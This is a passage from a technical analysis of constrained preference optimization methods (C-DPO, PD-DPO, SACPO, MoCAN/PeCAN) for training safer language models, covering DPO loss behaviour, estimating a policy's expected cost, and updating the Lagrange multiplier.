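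The loss can fall while both responses become less likely, because it depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred response and divides that of the rejected response by 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 0.39 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than either. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to this underspecified objective and adds constraints on how much probability can move between the two responses.

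A larger $\beta$ reduces the drift. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios, and the loss is nearly flat once the margin reaches about 5. Reaching that margin takes a log-ratio difference of 50 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 1 at $\beta = 5$. So even with hard labels, where $\beta$ no longer sets the exact trade-off with the scores, it still affects how far the policy moves before training slows down.

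This matters most when the labels are unreliable. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) reports DPO experiments on pairs that a model had judged itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model solved 5.1% of test problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, with $\beta = 5$, solved 13.6%, still fewer than with supervised fine-tuning. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) finds that the best $\beta$ depends strongly on label quality, and that the strong penalty needed for poor labels also prevents useful changes to the model. C-DPO's labels are surely better than the self-judged ones, but its cost model orders about a quarter of BeaverTails pairs differently from the human annotators, and Liu and colleagues report results only for $\beta = 0.1$.

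#### Responses outside the pairs

Each stored pair contains only two of the many possible responses to a prompt. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if good responses are missing from the data, the DPO loss has no gradient that directly raises their probability, however low the loss gets. The policy can still learn to refuse a dangerous request from refusals to other prompts, but this depends on how well the network generalizes.

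Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it trains on the policy's own responses. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarizes a result by Song and colleagues that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if its data covers the whole range of possible responses, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes how on-policy versions of DPO narrow this gap by generating and labeling new responses after each update. C-DPO already generates several responses per prompt in every round and scores them to measure the policy's cost. Liu and colleagues use these responses only for that measurement, but C-DPO could also rank them by the combined score and add them to the training pairs with little extra computation.

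*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that lowering the DPO loss is not theoretically guaranteed to raise expected reward. The training loss therefore can't show whether the policy has become more helpful or safer, so both have to be measured separately.

#### When the preferred response stays less likely

Yang and colleagues identify another limit. Let $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x)$, which is positive when a policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, and let $\Delta > 0$ be that response's lead in the combined score. The formula for the ideal policy gives

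$$\delta_{\pi^*_\lambda} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

So the ideal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability only if $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} > -\Delta/\beta$. Suppose a refusal scores 2 points higher than a harmful answer, but its log-probability under the reference policy is 50 lower. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy reduces that gap by 20, to 30, so the harmful answer remains far more likely.

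Training past that point is slow because a pair's influence on the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference, and falls to 0.007 by the time the policy has closed the gap of 50.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) pursue the same objective only if this condition holds for every pair, which seems too strong. With Bradley-Terry labels, the DPO loss is lowest at the ideal policy's margin, regardless of which response the reference policy prefers. With hard labels, the equivalence fails even for pairs that meet the condition.

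This condition is more useful as a warning that a policy trained with DPO can fit every label and still be more likely to give the harmful answer. This can happen because the loss rewards improvement over the reference policy. C-DPO can partly compensate by raising $\lambda$ when the measured cost is too high, which increases the lead of the less harmful response.

Yang and colleagues' own remedy adds a margin to the DPO loss to push the model to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of conversational ability, from 28.9% with DPO to 32.6%. They did not test it on safety.

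### PD-DPO's alternative to relabeling

Du and colleagues rewrite the probability of the human harmlessness labels in terms of the policy they want to train, so PD-DPO doesn't need labels that follow the combined score.

The derivation starts from the same formula as C-DPO's, which expresses the combined score through the ideal policy. Solving it for the cost gives

$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\lambda(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \beta\log Z_\lambda(x)\right).$$

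Let $y_h$ be the response that annotators marked as more harmful and $y_s$ the safer one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this label is $\sigma(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_s))$. Substituting the expression for $c$ cancels the partition function, as in ordinary DPO:

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_s) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\lambda(y_h|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h|x)} + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\lambda(y_s|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s|x)}\right]\right).$$

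The reward difference is still unknown. To avoid training a reward model, Du and colleagues first train a policy $\pi_r$ with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels. The same relationship between score and policy, now at $\lambda = 0$, gives

$$r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_s) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_h|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_s|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s|x)}.$$

With this substitution, all the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel. Replacing the ideal policy with the policy in training, $\pi$, and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

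$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s|x)}{\pi_r(y_s|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h|x)}{\pi_r(y_h|x)}\right]\right).$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss on harmlessness labels, with two changes: the helpful model $\pi_r$ is the reference policy, and $\beta/\lambda$ replaces $\beta$.

The pair from the previous section in which A's reward is 2 higher than B's and its cost is 4 higher shows the effect. With $\beta = 0.1$ and exact training, $\pi_r$ shifts the log-odds by 20 toward A. The harmlessness step then shifts them toward B by $4\lambda/\beta$, a shift of 16 at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 24 at $\lambda = 0.6$. As $\lambda$ rises between these values, the net shift changes smoothly from 4 toward A to 4 toward B. It passes zero at $\lambda = 0.5$, where C-DPO's label would suddenly flip.

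Each pair has only one human label, so a flexible network can overfit individual pairs here too. But annotators often disagree about harmlessness, so labels on similar pairs sometimes conflict, and these conflicts give the network some information about how clear-cut each comparison is.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) had already derived the same loss in a different way. Wachi, Tran and colleagues observed that the factor $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$ in the ideal policy splits into one factor for reward and one for cost, so training for helpfulness and then for safety gives the same ideal policy as training for both at once. The two steps can use different prompts. Their method, SACPO, uses a value of $\beta/\lambda$ chosen in advance, while PD-DPO's full algorithm updates $\lambda$ between rounds.

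The SACPO model that Du and colleagues tested uses $\beta/\lambda = 0.025$, the same value as PD-DPO at $\lambda = 4$. They report better results for PD-DPO, but because the loss is the same at this setting, any advantage here would have to come from other parts of the training, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the starting model.

#### Two trained models instead of three

PD-DPO gets the reward differences from $\pi_r$ and the cost information from the human labels, so it trains only two models, $\pi_r$ and the final policy, while C-DPO trains three. This saves the most training when a model trained for helpfulness already exists.

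The saving is smaller in practice, because C-DPO used ready-made score models and needs neither of them in memory while the policy trains.

PD-DPO still needs a way to measure cost to update $\lambda$. In the theoretical version, people judge whether new responses are safe. In the experiments, the adaptive version uses an existing cost model instead, so it also relies on three networks, although Du and colleagues train only two of them. The other versions they tested fix $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and need no cost model for training.

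#### The special case of a zero multiplier

Solving for the cost requires dividing by $\lambda$, so the loss is undefined at $\lambda = 0$. In that case, cost does not affect the ideal policy, and harmlessness labels contain no information about that policy. The ideal policy is $\pi_r$, which a program can return without further training.

In theory, the loss approaches this case smoothly, because the ideal shift away from $\pi_r$, which is $\lambda/\beta$ times the cost difference, goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. In practice, a very small $\lambda$ could make training unstable, because $\beta/\lambda$ becomes large and tiny changes in the policy then produce large changes in the margin. C-DPO avoids this problem because it never divides by $\lambda$. Du and colleagues' theoretical algorithm allows $\lambda$ to reach zero, but their implementation updates $\log \lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$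 positive.

#### How much reward data PD-DPO needs

PD-DPO gets all its information about reward from $\pi_r$. To test how good $\pi_r$ has to be, Du and colleagues trained $\pi_r$ on different shares of about 27,000 helpfulness comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, then trained the final policy at $\lambda = 3$. Separate reward and cost models scored the answers.

| Share of reward data | Helpfulness (average reward) | Harmlessness (average cost, sign reversed) |
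|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 10.60 |
| 10% | −0.02 | 11.51 |
| 5% | −0.40 | 11.76 |
| 1% | −0.69 | 12.12 |

Cutting the data to 1%, about 270 comparisons, lowered helpfulness by 0.83 points and raised harmlessness by 1.5. Du and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to less accurate reward information.

The gain in harmlessness suggests another explanation. A model trained on so few comparisons probably stays close to the reference policy, so the reward differences it implies are small. Cost then counts for more at the same $\lambda$, much as if $\lambda$ were higher. All four policies are far safer than a cost limit of zero requires, with average costs below −10. An algorithm that adjusted $\lambda$ to reach the limit could lower $\lambda$ and perhaps recover some of the lost helpfulness. Because Du and colleagues kept $\lambda$ fixed, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of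 poorer reward information from the effect of the greater relative weight on cost.

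## Estimating the expected cost of a trained policy

After each round of training, C-DPO needs the average cost of the new policy's responses to adjust the multiplier. The cost limit minus this average is the slope of the dual function, which the right multiplier minimizes.

### The slope of the dual function

Written out at the best policy for $\lambda$, the dual function is

$$g(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\lambda}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\lambda}[c] - C_{\text{limit}}\big).$$

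A change in $\lambda$ affects this value directly, through the factor in front of the bracket, and indirectly, because a different policy becomes the best one. For small changes the indirect effect vanishes. The policy $\pi^*_\lambda$ already maximizes the Lagrangian, so shifting it slightly leaves the value almost unchanged, much as a small step from the top of a hill hardly changes the height. Only the direct effect remains, and Liu and colleagues obtain

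$$\frac{dg}{d\lambda} = C_{\text{limit}} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\lambda}[c].$$

With a limit of zero and an average cost of 3, the slope of the dual function is −3. The function falls as $\lambda$ rises, so its minimum lies at a higher $\lambda$. If the average cost is −3 instead, the minimum lies at a lower $\lambda$, unless $\lambda$ is already zero. Neither the reward nor the KL divergence appears in the slope.

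One measurement is enough to show the direction because the ideal policy's average cost never rises when $\lambda$ does. Huang and colleagues show that the second derivative of the dual function is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. A variance can't be negative, so the slope of the dual function never decreases as $\lambda$ grows, and the average cost therefore never rises.

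The formula for the slope is exact only for the ideal policy. Suppose the value of the Lagrangian at the trained policy $\pi$ is lower than at the ideal policy by $\varepsilon$. For a fixed $\pi$, the Lagrangian is a straight line in $\lambda$, and the dual function never drops below that line. So for any other multiplier $\lambda'$,

$$g(\lambda') \ge g(\lambda) - \varepsilon + (\lambda'-\lambda)\big(C_{\text{limit}} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\big).$$

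If the trained policy's average cost is 3 above the limit, the right multiplier can be at most $\varepsilon/3$ below the current one. The measured cost can therefore be badly misleading only when it is close to the limit or the trained policy is far from ideal. Nobody knows how large $\varepsilon$ is in C-DPO, and hard labels probably make it larger.

### What C-DPO generates in each round

C-DPO generates responses to estimate the new policy's expected cost, but not to train it, since the DPO loss uses only the stored pairs. In each round, Liu and colleagues draw 1,000 prompts at random from the training data and generate four responses to each using the new policy, with up to 512 tokens per response. The cost model scores these 4,000 responses, and their average score is the estimate. Over 15 rounds, this takes 60,000 responses.

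PPO computes the policy gradient from rollouts, so it has to generate new ones throughout training. C-DPO generates rollouts once per round, after that round's training, and they affect the policy only through $\lambda$. Generating them still takes time, and Huang and colleagues list the large batches of new responses among the main computational demands of methods that update the multiplier repeatedly. Liu and colleagues would ideally use every prompt in the dataset and many more responses, but they think this would take too much computation.

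The policy generates at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff for unlikely tokens, so the responses follow its own probabilities. This is necessary because the constraint limits the average cost over that distribution. If a product ran the same model at a lower temperature, the average cost would be different.

The prompts also come from the data the policy has just trained on. If the policy has learned to handle these prompts better than new ones, the estimate is too low for new prompts.

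### How precise the estimate is

Costs vary widely between responses, so even an average of 4,000 is uncertain. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $m$ the number of responses to each, $s$ the standard deviation of the cost over all responses, and $\rho$ the correlation between the costs of two responses to the same prompt. The standard error of the average is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{nm}}.$$

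For the policy trained at $\lambda = 0.4$, Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 16.70 on test prompts. With 1,000 prompts and four responses each, this gives:

| Correlation between responses to one prompt | Standard error of the average cost |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 (identical costs) | 0.53 |

The correlation is probably well above zero, because some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to harmful answers. The standard deviation also depends on the policy. It was 12.41 at $\lambda = 1$ and 18.63 for the model trained on reward alone, so the estimate tends to be noisier when $\lambda$ is low.

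An error of this size hardly matters in an early round whose average cost is 5 or 10 points from the limit, but near the limit it can reverse the sign of the slope. If a policy's true average cost is 0.3 above the limit, the measured average falls below the limit about 13% of the time with independent responses and nearly 30% of the time with fully correlated ones. In those cases, C-DPO would lower $\lambda$ when it should raise it.

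Liu and colleagues could have reduced the error without generating more text by sampling one response to each of 4,000 prompts, if the 15,000 training entries contain that many different prompts. The standard error would then be 0.26, however strongly responses to the same prompt are correlated. Repeated responses to one prompt add information about that prompt, but the constraint is on the average over all prompts.

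Using one random seed throughout may mean that every round draws the same 1,000 prompts. This would make comparisons between rounds more precise, but an unrepresentative sample would bias the estimated distance from the cost limit by about the same amount in every round. With fresh prompts, these errors would partly average out over the rounds.

### Reusing responses from the reference policy

The average cost of the ideal policy can also be estimated without training that policy or generating anything from it. The ideal policy is a reweighted version of the reference policy, so its average cost is a weighted average over the reference policy's responses. For a prompt $x$,

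$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_\lambda}[c(x,y)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w_\lambda(x,y)\,c(x,y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w_\lambda(x,y)\big]}, \qquad w_\lambda(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A program generates a large set of responses from the reference policy once and stores their rewards and costs. For any new $\lambda$, it only has to recompute the weights. C-DPO's stored pairs would not work here, because another model wrote them and each entry has only two responses.

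The same idea gives the whole dual function. The denominator above is the partition function $Z_\lambda(x)$. It is an average over the reference policy's responses, so a sample can estimate it even though nobody can compute it exactly. The highest value of the Lagrangian for one prompt is $\beta\log Z_\lambda(x) + \lambda C_{\text{limit}}$, so

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\, C_{\text{limit}}.$$

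Huang and colleagues derive this closed form for a constraint that requires a minimum improvement in safety over the reference policy, while the version here uses C-DPO's absolute limit. Minimizing this version over $\lambda \ge 0$ is a one-variable convex problem, which a computer can solve quickly once the scores are available.

#### How well it predicted the safety of trained models

For their test, Huang and colleagues generated 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. These 128,000 responses are about twice as many as C-DPO generates in all 15 rounds, but they can be reused for any cost limit and any $\beta$. They then predicted the gain in safety at eight multipliers, trained a model at each one, and measured its gain on separate test prompts. They defined safety as the negative of the cost given by the same cost model that C-DPO uses.

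| $\lambda$ | Predicted gain in safety | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the measured interval, one of them at its edge. The other two, at 0.50 and 0.90, are slightly too low, so those models were safer than predicted. Every prediction is within about 0.4 of the middle of its interval, a margin close to the standard error of C-DPO's direct measurement. This is a strong result for a method that predicts a model's safety before training.

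#### When a few responses carry all the weight

The weights are very uneven when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point lead in the combined score multiplies a response's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, compared with only 2.7 at $\beta = 1$. If one of 128 responses leads all the others by at least a point at $\beta = 0.1$, it receives at least 99.4% of the weight for that prompt, so the weighted average is nearly equal to the cost of the highest-scoring response.

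A sample can also miss the responses that the ideal policy would choose most often. Suppose a careful refusal has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, but its combined score is two points higher than that of the usual answers. Its weight is about 485 million times theirs, so the ideal policy would choose it more than 99% of the time. But a sample of 128 responses would contain it for only about one prompt in 7,800. For most prompts, the estimate would reflect only the usual answers, which the ideal policy almost never gives.

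Huang and colleagues observed a mild form of this problem. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, their method chose multipliers that were too large, especially when the required gain in safety was high. This is probably because small samples contain few of the safest responses, which makes the ideal policy seem less safe than it is at a given $\lambda$, so the method raises $\lambda$ to compensate. The larger multiplier errs toward safety but reduces helpfulness. The number of prompts mattered less, and the chosen multiplier was already stable with around 600 of them. In direct measurement, by contrast, extra prompts help more than extra responses to the same prompt.

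Even if the estimate is stable at 128 responses, much rarer responses could still change it. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a method that works only with the dual function, and they assume that a program can compute exact averages under the ideal policy. They note that this can be practical when each prompt has a limited list of candidate answers, but that it is a substantial assumption for free text. Slopes estimated from samples need a separate error analysis.

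#### The ideal policy and the trained one

The constraint has to hold for the policy that training produces, but even a perfect reweighted estimate would describe the ideal policy. The trained policy depends on the labels, the number of steps and what the network can represent. C-DPO's measurement includes all these effects because it uses the trained policy's own responses. If training barely changes the model, the measured cost will still be high, while the reweighted estimate will be the same as if training had succeeded.

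This makes the close match in the table a little surprising. It may arise partly because the estimate and the trained model fall short of the ideal policy in similar ways. The estimate cannot favor responses that are missing from its 128 samples, and limited training cannot move the model very far from the reference policy. If this is the reason, the match might be worse with longer training or a different $\beta$.

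### Choosing the multiplier before training

If the reweighted estimate is good enough, C-DPO's repeated rounds of training are unnecessary. A program can minimize the dual function first and then train one policy at the resulting $\lambda$. Huang and colleagues do this in MoCAN and PeCAN, which use stored scores for all the updates of $\lambda$ and train only one policy at the combined score.

MoCAN gets its scores from existing reward and safety models. Training took about 15 hours per model on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Liu and colleagues don't report a running time for C-DPO, so the time saved is hard to quantify, but 15 rounds of full training would take much longer than one.

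PeCAN replaces the score models with the log-probabilities of two DPO-trained policies, $\pi_r$ for helpfulness and $\pi_s$ for safety. Let

$$\ell_r = \log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad \ell_s = \log\frac{\pi_s(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

In theory, $\beta\ell_r$ and $\beta\ell_s$ equal the reward and the safety score, apart from unknown amounts that depend only on the prompt. PeCAN then chooses the $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimizes

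$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\ell_r + \lambda\big(\ell_s + d - b/\beta\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $b$ is the required gain in safety and $d = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_s)$. The average of $\ell_s$ over the reference policy's responses is $-d$, so $\ell_s + d$ measures how much safer a response is than the reference policy's average. The unknown amounts cancel because the requirement is relative. With an absolute limit such as C-DPO's, they would remain.

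Neither method can correct $\lambda$. If the trained policy is less safe than predicted, the user has to choose a stricter requirement, find a new multiplier and train again. The second attempt needs no new responses from the reference policy, but it turns a one-time method into a manual loop.

*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CAID. According to Du and colleagues, CAID extends the approach of Huang and colleagues from a single pass to several, and its theory concentrates on the gap between the ideal policy and the policies a neural network can represent. The ideal policy can be any probability distribution over responses, while a network with a fixed design can represent only some of them. This gap is one reason the reweighted estimate can differ from a trained policy's cost. Like C-DPO, CAID needs three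 models.

C-DPO could use a reweighted estimate to choose the starting value of $\lambda$, then correct it over a few rounds with direct measurement, since the trained policy may differ from the one the estimate assumes. This would reduce the number of rounds if the starting value is close, as it was in the experiments with MoCAN.

### Estimates from yes-or-no judgments

Direct measurement and reweighting both rely on a cost model. The theoretical version of PD-DPO relies on people instead. In each round, the new policy writes $N$ responses, and annotators judge each of them $M$ times as safe or unsafe. Du and colleagues assume that the probability of the answer "unsafe" is $\sigma(c)$, where $c$ is the true cost. If $q_i$ is the share of "unsafe" judgments for response $i$, inverting the logistic function gives the estimate

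$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}.$$

If seven of ten annotators call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85. If three of ten do, it is about −0.85. An even split gives zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe in the cost model.

On this scale, cost measures how widely people agree that a response is unsafe. A cost of 3 means that 95% of judgments would be "unsafe". A mildly harmful response that everyone recognizes as harmful can therefore have a higher cost than a dangerous one that annotators disagree about, and so count more toward a limit on the average cost.

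The estimated cost of a response is infinite when all its judgments agree. If all ten annotators say "safe", $q_i$ is zero and the estimate is minus infinity; if all ten say "unsafe", it is plus infinity. One such response makes the whole average infinite, and one of each kind leaves it undefined. Unanimous judgments are common. For a response with a true cost of −3, ten independent judgments all say "safe" about 62% of the time. At a cost of −10, only about one judgment in 22,000 would be "unsafe".

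Du and colleagues prove a bound on the error of $\tilde c$. One part shrinks with the square root of $N$ and the other with the square root of $M$, but the bound holds only if $M$ is large enough to make unanimous judgments very unlikely. If costs lie between −3 and 3, each of 15 rounds uses 1,000 responses, and the bound may fail with a probability of 5%, this condition requires at least 6,500 judgments of every response. That figure leaves out a term for the number of possible responses, which would raise it much further. The requirement also grows exponentially with the range of costs, so it would be impossible to meet in practice for costs as widely spread as those in C-DPO.

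One simple way to make the estimate usable is to add half a judgment to each count, so that ten "safe" judgments give $\log(0.5/10.5)$, or about −3.0. The average is then always finite, but every response that all ten annotators consider safe gets the same cost, however harmless it is.

Another option is to limit the share of unsafe judgments instead of the average cost. The program would use $\sigma(c)$ as the cost throughout, including in the combined score, and the slope of the dual function would be the permitted share minus the actual share. Estimating a share doesn't require a logarithm, so the estimate stays finite even when all judgments agree. One judgment on each of 1,000 independent responses would estimate a share of 10% with a standard error of about one percentage point. Each response would also contribute between zero and one, so an extremely safe response could no longer offset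 several unsafe ones.

The adaptive version of PD-DPO uses a cost model instead of human judgments, and its listed window for averaging cost is 128 responses, compared with 4,000 in C-DPO. Du and colleagues tested different cost limits, and their results suggest that the outcome is very noisy. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 changed the final model's average reward from −10.0 to −4.3 and its average cost, measured with a different cost model, from 3.0 to 4.5. The 0.005 difference in the limit is far too small to explain this change, so most of it probably comes from chance in the training or in the cost estimates.

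## Updating the multiplier

After measuring the average cost of a round's policy, C-DPO changes the multiplier in proportion to the distance from the cost limit:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \alpha\,\big(\hat c_t - C_{\text{limit}}\big).$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is the measured average cost in round $t$, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far $\lambda$ moves for each unit of cost above or below the limit. The rule is gradient descent on the dual function, whose slope is the limit minus the average cost. If the policy is too harmful, $\lambda$ rises and cost gets more weight in the next relabeling. $\lambda$ falls when the policy is safer than the limit requires, which gives helpfulness more weight. $\lambda$ stops changing when the average cost equals the limit.

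### C-DPO's run

Liu and colleagues start at $\lambda = 0.5$ with a step size of 0.04 and a cost limit of 0, and run 15 rounds. An average cost of 5 therefore raises $\lambda$ by 0.2. In their training curves, $\lambda$ settles around 0.4 after several rounds, and they place the best value at rounds 8 and 9. On test prompts, the policy trained at $\lambda = 0.4$ had an average cost of −0.58, just below the limit.

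The rule keeps a running total of how far each round was from the limit. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

$$\lambda_T = \lambda_0 + \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat c_t - C_{\text{limit}}\big).$$

A fall in the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore means the measured costs add up to −2.5, or about −0.3 per round over eight updates. Some rounds may have been over the limit, but the others were far enough under it to offset them.

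Sampling error has little effect on $\lambda$ at this step size. The estimated error in the average cost of C-DPO's 4,000 responses is 0.26 to 0.53, which moves $\lambda$ by 0.01 to 0.02.

### Keeping the multiplier from going negative

The constrained problem requires $\lambda \ge 0$, but C-DPO's update does not enforce this. Huang and colleagues object that the update therefore minimizes the dual function over all real numbers and may not solve the original problem.

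The omission matters when the limit is loose. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained on reward alone had an average cost of 12.45. With a limit of 15, that policy would be acceptable, and the right multiplier would be zero. But the rule would keep lowering $\lambda$ below zero because the cost is under the limit. With a negative $\lambda$, the combined score $r - \lambda c$ adds points for harm, so training would make the policy more harmful until its average cost reached the limit of 15.

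In the published run, the multiplier never came close to zero. From a starting value of 0.5, a single update would bring it to zero only if the average cost were −12.5 or lower.

The simplest remedy is to clip the result at zero:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \alpha(\hat c_t - C_{\text{limit}})\big).$$

Huang and colleagues use this projection when they minimize the dual function on stored responses. The theoretical version of PD-DPO, by Du and colleagues, also clips from above and keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and $2\rho$, where $\rho$ is an upper bound on the right multiplier. Such a bound exists whenever some policy $\bar\pi$ stays strictly below the limit. Let $f$ be the objective, reward minus the KL penalty, and let $s$ be the distance of $\bar\pi$'s average cost below the limit. At the right multiplier $\lambda^*$, the highest value of the Lagrangian is $f(\pi^*)$, where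 $\pi^*$ is the solution of the constrained problem. The policy $\bar\pi$ can't exceed that value, so $f(\bar\pi) + \lambda^* s \le f(\pi^*)$, and

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{f(\pi^*) - f(\bar\pi)}{s}.$$

A model that refuses every harmful question could serve as $\bar\pi$. Nobody knows $f(\pi^*)$ in advance, so Du and colleagues treat the upper limit as a hyperparameter and set it to 10.

An upper limit on $\lambda$ would help C-DPO too. Once $\lambda$ is above the highest flip point in the data, raising it changes no labels, but the rule keeps raising it as long as the policy exceeds the cost limit. If further training brings the cost below the limit, $\lambda$ has to fall back to the highest flip point before any label changes again.

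Another way to keep $\lambda$ positive is to update its logarithm, as Du and colleagues do in their experiments. With plain gradient descent on $\log\lambda$, the rule becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\lambda_t(\hat c_t - C_{\text{limit}})\big).$$

The exponential is always positive, so $\lambda$ can approach zero but never reach it. The drawback is that the size of each change is now roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$. Suppose the average cost is 5 above the limit and the step size is 0.04. In one update, the ordinary rule raises $\lambda$ by 0.2 whatever its starting value. The logarithmic rule raises it by only 0.00002 if it starts at 0.01, but by about 8.6 if it starts at 5. A multiplier that has fallen to 0.01 would take nearly 500 rounds to return to 0.5.

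### How large a step can be

A good step size depends on how strongly the average cost reacts to $\lambda$. The ideal policy's average cost for a prompt is the weighted average given earlier, in which each of the reference policy's responses has the weight $w_\lambda = \exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$. Raising $\lambda$ slightly changes each weight at the rate $-c\,w_\lambda/\beta$. Differentiating the weighted average gives

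$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\lambda}[c] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\lambda}[c^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\lambda}[c]^2\Big) = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*_\lambda}(c)}{\beta}.$$

Averaging over prompts and reversing the sign gives the curvature of the dual function,

$$g''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*_\lambda(\cdot|x)}(c(x,y))\big].$$

Only the variance within each prompt matters. If one prompt always leads to harmful answers and another always leads to harmless ones, the overall variance is large, but changing $\lambda$ has no effect because the policy can only move probability between answers to the same prompt.

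Let $L$ be the curvature near the right multiplier $\lambda^*$. There the average cost differs from the limit by about $-L(\lambda-\lambda^*)$, so one update gives

$$\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda^* \approx (1-\alpha L)\,(\lambda_t-\lambda^*).$$

If $\alpha$ is below $1/L$, $\lambda$ approaches $\lambda^*$ from one side. If $\alpha$ is between $1/L$ and $2/L$, $\lambda$ overshoots $\lambda^*$ at each update, but by less each time. Above $2/L$, each overshoot is larger than the last and $\lambda$ does not converge.

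The largest usable step size for the multiplier depends on the scale of the cost model's scores. Doubling all the scores quadruples their variance, so the largest usable step falls to a quarter of its previous size. A step of 0.04 that works for one cost model may fail with another.

#### Bounds from theory

Huang and colleagues prove that clipped gradient descent converges with a step of $\beta/G$, where $G$ is the largest absolute value of the safety score. They take $G/\beta$ as the highest possible curvature. This looks like a slip, because the variance of a score between $-G$ and $G$ can be as high as $G^2$. The general bound is therefore $G^2/\beta$, and the safe step is $\beta/G^2$. With $G = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the safe step is 0.00025 instead of 0.005. Both steps are very cautious because they are based on the worst possible spread of scores.

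In their test on stored responses, Huang and colleagues used a constant step of one and started from $\lambda = 1$. The multiplier converged quickly for the safety requirements they plotted, but their predictions of safety at different multipliers suggest that it wouldn't for every requirement. Between $\lambda = 1.25$ and $\lambda = 2$, the predicted safety rises by about 1 per unit of $\lambda$, well within the limit for a step of one. Around $\lambda = 0.5$, it rises by about 7 per unit, so the same step would overshoot further each time.

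Du and colleagues choose the step from the planned number of rounds $K$ and the largest absolute cost $C_{\max}$:

$$\eta = \frac{\lambda_1}{C_{\max}\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the starting multiplier. With costs up to 20 and C-DPO's 15 rounds and starting value of 0.5, this gives about 0.006, a sixth of C-DPO's step. The starting value can't be zero under this rule, since the step would then be zero too.

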